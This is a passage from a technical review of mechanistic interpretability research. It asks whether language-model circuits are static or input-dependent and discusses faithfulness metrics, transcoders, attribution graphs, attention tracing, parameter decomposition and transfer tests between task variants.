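Zhang and colleagues multiply each component's importance by this number. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings matched or beat those of EAP and its variants. But the multiplication is unhelpful for finding out whether a circuit is static, because it gives a lower rank to components that different examples use differently, and a researcher would want those components flagged.

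### Looking at the worst inputs

The direct remedy is to score the circuit on individual prompts and look at the failures. For three published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between model and circuit on all one million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
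|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst indirect-object pair, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the model predicts "Tiffany" while the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. From this and other evidence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. This would be input-dependent selection, but the list of worst pairs is weak evidence for it because all four pairs with a kiss come from the same clean prompt.

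The corrupted prompts may explain these failures at least as much as the clean inputs do. Five of the ten pairs share a corrupted prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" is a natural continuation of that prompt, so the circuit's answer probably reflects information that entered through the patched edges. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs share a corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicts "file" although the clean prompt never mentions it. A researcher would have to show that the circuit fails on a clean input with many different corrupted prompts before attributing the failure to that input.

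The Greater-Than circuit performed best, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's top answer was still the correct name, which is odd for divergences above 13, so the ranking of the pairs is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

A sample can only bound how common failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to use the observed 96th percentile as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236 samples. Neither bound rules out a rarer kind of prompt on which the circuit fails completely.

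### What the ablation removes

The prompt pairing was deliberately more demanding than in the original work. Conmy and colleagues' indirect-object pairs differed only in the names, so the edges outside the circuit still carried the right place and object. When any clean prompt can be paired with any corrupted one, the place and object change too, and the circuit has to supply information that those edges previously carried. A circuit may be faithful under the first test but not the second, and both results can be correct.

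*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* makes the general point that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. It lists six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to put in
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

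It compares seven earlier studies, and no two match on all of these. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads.

More formal tests make it easier to say when a circuit has failed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for three requirements: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and the circuit has no superfluous parts. The paper applies these tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits serve as a control because they show that a real circuit can do well on the tests.

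### The same edge at different positions

ACDC and EAP average over prompts, and they also treat an edge as equally relevant at every token position, so the circuit includes it at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that result. An edge with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another can score near zero. An edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is vital at a single position.

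They measured the first error on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by ranking edges twice, once by summing scores across positions, so that positive and negative scores could cancel, and once by summing their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. The second error was about as large.

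Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head at one position reads from another, by estimating the effect of changing a single query, key or value. On Greater-Than, it found circuits with similar faithfulness to those from older methods and orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the older methods have to keep an edge at every position even if it has an effect at only one.

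Comparing prompts of different lengths takes an extra step, because the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues use what they call a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is labelled as the subject, as is "Black Plague" in a longer prompt. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and averages them across prompts. A mechanism that does the same job at token 4 in one prompt and token 5 in another then counts as one mechanism, which is usually what people mean when they call a circuit static. However, the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and averaging over prompts can still merge two groups like those in the table above.

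Haklay and colleagues also report "hard faithfulness", the share of prompts on which the circuit's top token matches the model's. Since each prompt passes or fails separately, a success on one can't offset an error on another. But a circuit can pass while giving the matching token a much lower probability than the model does.

### Evidence for a static circuit

A claim that a circuit is static should first specify the range of inputs, the type of component and the ablation method. The circuit then has to be faithful on each input in that range, or on a stated share of them with the failures described. Mean faithfulness is not enough, because a mean of 87% could come from a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's performance on every prompt, or from one that recovers all of it on most prompts and none on the others.

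A circuit that merges two mechanisms can be faithful on every input, so researchers also need to test whether each part is necessary across the range of inputs. They can remove each head or edge from the circuit in turn and report on how many inputs the output changes by more than a set tolerance. Backup heads can hide a head's importance in this test. Removing the backups first solves this problem, but researchers should remove the same ones on every prompt. Otherwise, the test no longer shows that one circuit serves every prompt.

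Hanna and colleagues found that finding separate circuits for different groups of inputs and counting the components they share is a shortcut that can mislead. Their circuit for naming a capital's country and their circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains the difference.

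## How can the computation on a single input be traced?

Averaging over a dataset can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Several methods avoid this by tracing the computation on one prompt at a time, so researchers can compare the traces. To keep a trace readable, though, each method holds part of the model fixed or replaces it with something simpler, so the trace doesn't show any input-dependence in that part.

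### Transcoders

MLPs are hard to trace because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few "features", directions from a large learned dictionary that often correspond to recognisable concepts. But they describe only an MLP's input and output activations, not how the MLP turns one into the other. A researcher can measure the effect of an earlier feature on a later one by patching or taking a gradient, but the result holds only for that input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature. Patching on one prompt can reveal this, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

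Their solution is to train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The training loss is the squared difference between this output and the real MLP's, plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector $d$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. At a given token, feature $i$ directly contributes

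$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a later feature $j$, leaving normalisation aside. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a virtual weight between two features, and it is the same for every prompt.

Suppose the Polish-surname feature has the decoder vector $(1, 2, 0)$ and the later feature has the encoder vector $(0.5, 0.5, 4)$. Their dot product is 1.5 for every input. On a text with no surnames, the earlier feature's activation is 0, so it contributes nothing to the later feature. On a text that mentions Kowalski, its activation might be 2, so it contributes 3. This is input-dependent selection among features, because the input changes which features contribute without changing any weight. Even with the contribution of 3, the later feature stays inactive if its bias is −4, unless other features add more than 1.

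The fixed half of the formula is informative without any prompt. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

They handle attention similarly. The contribution of a position to a feature through a head is the head's attention weight on that position times a product of fixed matrices and the residual stream there. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, likewise used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to make the paths through MLPs and through heads' value and output matrices strictly linear. Both methods use the attention weights computed on the prompt without explaining them.

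Transcoders also don't show what the original neurons do. Two prompts could activate the same transcoder feature while the real MLP uses different neurons for each, or activate different features while the MLP uses the same neurons. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders on sparsity and on preserving the model's predictions. Preserving predictions is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the transcoder and the MLP work in the same way.

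### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Attribution graphs use the same arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used them to trace single prompts through an 18-layer model and through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. It replaced the models' MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP at once is a severe test because errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts where the original gave its top token a probability of at least 80%.

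For each prompt they therefore build a "local replacement model". It adds the transcoder's errors back in, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The output now matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

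$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ can change with the prompt, even though it looks like the fixed weight in the transcoder formula. It sums every linear path between the two features, and the paths through attention heads include the frozen attention weights. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 on two prompts, and a head's value and output matrices connect it to $t$ with a strength of 2. If the head gives the relevant position a weight of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on the other, the edge falls from 3.6 to 0.4. The graphs would show this difference, but they wouldn't show that a change in attention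 caused it.

Attribution graphs often leave out the most important part of the computation, which is why an attention head attends where it does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph contains edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which show only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the text. The graph omits the connection that makes induction work, from the previous-token head to the key input of the induction head. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs essentially useless.

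Comparisons between prompts can also miss features that matter because they were suppressed, since the graphs show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would leave out these suppressed features, although the model answers partly because they are inactive.

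Features can also be too specific. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them, and larger transcoders produced even narrower features. The model may well use one mechanism for all twelve prompts, even though their graphs have no "say 'during'" feature in common and so look like strong evidence of selection. Ameisen and colleagues usually deal with this by grouping related features by hand.

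The graphs describe the original model less accurately when the features are more layers apart. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, the changes were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A difference between two graphs that depends on a long chain of features therefore needs an intervention in the original model to confirm it.

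### Why a head attends where it does

A follow-up to the graphs explains the attention scores themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a score, before the softmax, is a product of the stream at two positions. Let $\Omega$ be the product of a head's query and key matrices. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $f'_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score is

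$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(f_i^\top \Omega\, f'_j\big),$$

plus terms for biases and errors. The bracket is fixed, so the input-dependence is in the activations, and a pair contributes only if both of its features are active.

In the first half of the induction mechanism, attention heads moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally" because features for first names at "Sally" matched features for titles ("Aunt", "Mr.") at the word before. Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" carried a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and instead predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, apparently because other heads compensated when fewer were changed.

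The heads that carry information can vary with the input. In one example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers draw on fairly similar features on "banana", but through different heads. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" attend to it when the colour doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

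This is better evidence of selection than a difference between two graphs, because the experimenters changed the condition that supposedly controls the selection and the heads responded as predicted. However, the evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model. To show that the two prompts need different heads, experimenters would also have to ablate the discordance heads and find that the answer about yellow bananas stays the same, and then do the reverse.

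To find which head is responsible for an edge, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. With this change, effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Explaining one attention score also doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at other positions too. A head may attend to one word mainly because the alternatives scored low.

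Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) decompose attention scores without a dictionary of features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they split the space shared by a head's queries and keys into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. Scores are high when the query and key line up within one of these parts.

### Tracing attention from a single run

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present ACC++, a method that accounts for the competition between positions. It needs only one forward pass on one prompt, with no transcoder and no corrupted prompt for comparison. ACC++ belongs to a line of work on the directions through which heads communicate. An earlier paper in this line, *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), traced parts of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and described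 redundant paths in it.

The starting point is again the matrix $\Omega$. Singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, $u_k$ for the query side and $v_k$ for the key side, with strengths $\sigma_k$:

$$x_t^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

Since $x_t$ is a sum of earlier components' outputs, Franco and colleagues treat the part of each component's output that lies along each direction $u_k$ as a separate candidate "signal". They do the same for $x_s$ and $v_k$. They then use integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.

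For example, let three signals contribute the following amounts to a head's scores at three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 5 |

After the softmax, position 1 has an attention weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 2) \approx 0.96$. Removing A reduces it to 0.58, and removing B as well reduces it to 0.33. With $\tau = 0.5$, the circuit includes A and B, but with $\tau = 0.6$ it would include only A. Signal C contributes most to the score, but it raises the scores of all three positions equally, so it does not change the attention weights and is not in the circuit.

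Tracing a whole circuit begins with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer. The procedure finds the signals behind each head's attention, then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for ACC, the previous version of the method. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the circuits shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

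These figures aren't comparable with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a 205-node circuit must include some components more than once, presumably because they act at several token positions.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Because their method finds a separate circuit for each prompt, they could also compare circuits within one task. They found that the circuits for the indirect-object task fall into distinct clusters.

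The removal test holds everything after the attention weight fixed. A signal can be necessary for a head's attention on a prompt where the head makes no difference to the answer, for instance because a backup head would replace it. In separate ablations on the indirect-object task, removing some of the signals often, but not always, changed the model's performance. The edges also explain only where heads attend. ACC++ can include an MLP as the source of a signal, but it doesn't show which neurons or features inside the MLP produced it, so it can't reveal selection at that level.

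### Weights that apply to every prompt

Comparing single-prompt traces is laborious. It would be easier to read the fixed connections between features directly and see which ones each input uses. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5, with strong fixed connections from a feature for "6 + 9" and another for "7 + 8". The sum 36 + 59 activates the "6 + 9" feature and 37 + 58 would activate the "7 + 8" feature, so the two sums would use different parts of the same fixed graph.

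Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the fixed connections hard to interpret. Many of them are interference, large only because features share directions in the stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying single prompts in the first place. One way to filter it out is to multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $j$ to feature $i$ by how often the two are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

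$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i]}\,V_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the receiving feature and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a dataset. Two features that are never active together get a score of zero, however large the weight between them. But this also happens if one feature always suppresses the other, so the filter can delete the connections that switch parts of a circuit off.

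Better filters may not be enough. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* wrote out every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of these improved the model's predictions on average, if only slightly, so removing all the harmful and useless weights would still leave tens of millions. The paper suggests that it would be better to find different units for describing the model.

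### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the model's own weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A small trained network then predicts the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent on input $x$. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means that we can weaken or remove it without changing the output.

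Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. An important subcomponent stays as it is, while an unimportant one can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The loss, averaged over inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$ penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and $D$ compares the model's outputs under the randomly weakened weights $W'$ with its outputs under the original weights. The last term rewards low importance. Without it, the network could predict an importance of 1 for everything and never remove anything. The full loss also has a term, with coefficient $\beta_2$, for weakening only one layer at a time.

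This criterion is stricter than the one for $U(x)$, because the output must stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, not only when all of them are. In the earlier example of the circuit that isn't cardinally minimal, $U(x)$ is $\{v_1\}$, but parameter decomposition would also count $v_2$ and $v_3$ as important.

The method worked well on toy models. One model compresses five input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, so each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present. The method recovered the five columns almost exactly. A harder model computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 input features with only 50 neurons. The method split its input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and its output matrix into 50 that were all active together on nearly any input. In this report's terms, the input matrix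 shows selection and the output matrix is static.

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, instead split the same output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature, which would make that matrix input-dependent as well. The method estimated importance from gradients, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input should use on average. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think a poor choice of that number caused the split, which they consider a mistake. They are probably right, since their own version reproduces the network's computations more closely, but they admit that they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. Their method also splits the matrix if $\beta_3$ is too high, so even in a toy model, a setting can make a static mechanism look input-dependent.

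Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The loss in their version, VPD, has five terms, two of them new. One searches for the most damaging combination of removals, and the other penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. They added the second because some subcomponents appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input. A list of important subcomponents wouldn't show which of the two computations a subcomponent was taking part in.

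The analysis decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each token position. Unlike an attribution graph, this analysis doesn't freeze attention, because it decomposes the query and key matrices too. The subcomponents in attention layers usually span several heads, so two inputs could rely on the same heads but on different subcomponents.

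Training directly rewards a low percentage, and Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input, so the 2.1% shouldn't be read as a measurement of how much of the model an input needs. The evidence for selection is that the model still works without the other subcomponents, though so far only moderately well. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

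The search for damaging removals also shows that subcomponents judged unimportant can matter in combination. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search to 25.3 after 160. The authors argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that the output bears little resemblance to the original model's.

The method could in principle measure how much of the model different inputs use, because the number of important subcomponents can vary between tokens. The published averages range from 18.9 subcomponents per position in the second layer to 92.0 in the last. They would have to be broken down by the difficulty of the text to show whether harder inputs use more of the model.

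## Do different inputs to the same task run through different circuits?

There are two ways to compare the circuits for two groups of prompts. Overlap is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(C_i, C_j) = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}.$$

A transfer test runs the circuit for one group on the other group's prompts. This is better evidence than measuring overlap, because two circuits can share few edges and still work equally well on both groups. Of the four studies discussed here, only the one by Rai and colleagues relies on transfer tests. The other three measure overlap, and one of them adds ablations.

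### Mixing two tasks on purpose

A search over a mixed dataset can in principle merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues checked whether this happens in real models by mixing tasks deliberately. Besides the indirect-object task, they used addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding, which tests whether the model keeps track of which object is in which box. After "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", for example, it should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, from the other, or from both in equal parts, and kept the top 5% of edges. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

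| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task is useless on the other, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Its scores give no sign that it contains two mechanisms.

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contained about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matched that circuit's score. The other 57% must have been unnecessary, at least when the entity-binding edges were present. Two circuits for the same behaviour could therefore differ in many edges and still use the same mechanism.

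The mixture can be uneven. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched the dedicated indirect-object circuit once 40% of the prompts came from that task and the rest from sequence completion. Patching every edge directly, instead of estimating its effect from gradients, also produced a merged circuit for these two tasks. But when Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on addition and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly left out entity binding.

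### Transfer between variants of one task

To see whether a single task can also involve several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. The variants change the number of items, the syntax or the vocabulary, for example by replacing the names in the indirect-object task with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and compared variants that differ in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models. The shortfall when the circuit for variant $i$ replaces variant $j$'s own circuit is

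$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$.

They set a noise floor because small shortfalls can arise by chance. For each variant, they drew two random samples with replacement from its 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference between the scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. The median floor was 0.056. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds both variants' floors.

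| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task in two models, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All nine sequence-completion pairs transfer in both directions, as we'd expect if one induction mechanism handles every variant.

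The noise floor is probably too low, because it accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Repeating the circuit search on new prompts would also change the circuit. Rai and colleagues report that circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's data have a Jaccard index of only 0.58. A stricter test would find several circuits for each variant and check whether a circuit from another variant does worse than all of them.

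One of the largest shortfalls is in Qwen, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the eighth object, the first-object circuit scores 0.27, while the eighth-object circuit scores 0.93. (In the paper's main text, the first-object circuit falls from 0.93, but in the full results it scores 0.80 on its own prompts.) The eighth-object circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first object, which counts as a successful transfer because only a shortfall can count as a failure.

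Rai and colleagues suggest that in a one-way transfer like this, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that the search found a poor circuit for one of the variants. In Qwen, replacing the comma between the two clauses of an entity-binding prompt with a full stop gives a one-way transfer. The full-stop circuit scores 0.53 on comma prompts, where the comma circuit scores 1.10. But the full-stop circuit also scores only 0.45 on full-stop prompts, where the comma circuit scores 1.07, so a poor circuit is a better explanation than a special mechanism for full stops.

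The seven pairs that fail in both directions are harder to dismiss. Four are from the indirect-object task, and three of these are the change from names to letters, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scores 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The other three pairs involve the eighth object in entity binding, and two of them are less convincing. In Qwen, the eighth-object circuit fails on questions about the fourth object because it scores 0.92 and the fourth object's own circuit scores 0.98, a gap only just above the noise floor of 0.053. It also fails on the third object because it scores 0.96 and that object's own circuit scores 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour.

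Overlap between two circuits poorly predicts the results of these transfer tests. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Llama, two of the sequence-completion circuits have an index of only 0.40 but transfer in both directions.

### Grouping prompts without labels

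All of these variants were the researchers' own guesses about where a mechanism might change. Rai and colleagues therefore also propose finding the groups from the model's behaviour, before searching for any circuit. Their clustering method has five steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
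3. Compress these lists of up to a million zeros and ones to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers by k-means clustering.
5. Find one circuit for each group in the usual way.

When the dataset contained several tasks, every cluster held prompts from only one of them. Within a task, the method recovered the clearest differences, putting the two variants into different clusters for the seven pairs that fail both ways. For four of them, the circuits from those clusters each covered a different variant. Random groups of the same size produced a boundary for two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clusters weren't consistently more informative than random groups.

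The method can't yet determine how many mechanisms a task has. Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters for mixed tasks with a standard statistic, but when a task had only two or three variants, the same statistic typically gave ten clusters, so they set the number of clusters to the number of variants. Clustering also has the same weakness as overlap, since it groups prompts by which edges score highly. Having a separate circuit for each cluster makes it possible to check the groups by transfer.

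### Name order and wording

In GPT-2 small, the clusters for the indirect-object task split roughly by name order. Some prompts mention the indirect object first ("When Mary and John…", called ABBA), and others mention it second ("When John and Mary…", called BABA). Franco and colleagues found the same split when they traced each prompt separately with ACC++. They treated each circuit as a set of edges and the directions those edges use, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance. GPT-2 small's circuits formed one ABBA cluster and one BABA cluster, and the 15 sentence templates made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording instead.

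In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9 appears in the circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. It is one of the name movers, heads that copy the answer, that Wang and colleagues identified. In a typical BABA prompt, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", which makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". This signal can't work for ABBA prompts, where the answer is the first name, and there the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues call their signal descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive, because a language model wrote and judged them.

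The name mover alone would therefore look static, even though which signals reach it depends on the input. Franco and colleagues found something similar when they translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for the multilingual model mGPT. Its circuits grouped first by template and then by language, although the languages shared many components.

These groups are based on overlap between circuits, but the transfer scores suggest a less clear separation. Rai and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, well below the BABA circuit's 0.85. But the BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. Direct patching gave the same asymmetry, with the BABA circuit scoring 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The BABA circuit's edges therefore seem to be enough for both orders. This is evidence against two entirely separate circuits,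 but it is consistent with the ACC++ result, since one edge can carry different signals on different prompts. In Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts share a cluster, so the split may be specific to GPT-2.

### Agreement templates

The most extreme difference is in subject–verb agreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in different templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

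Their scoring method, CEAP, is a variation on EAP-IG. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps, EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big),$$

where $M$ is the measure of the model's output, $a$ is one entry of the activation on an edge, $x^k$ is the input at step $k$ and $a^k$ is the value of $a$ there. Suppose the activation rises by 3 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and then stays still while the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, but CEAP gives 0, because the activation never changed while the output was sensitive to it. Wu and colleagues found that when they drew new prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits were at least as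 stable as EAP-IG's, and often more so. Instability of that kind is therefore unlikely to explain a near-total lack of overlap.

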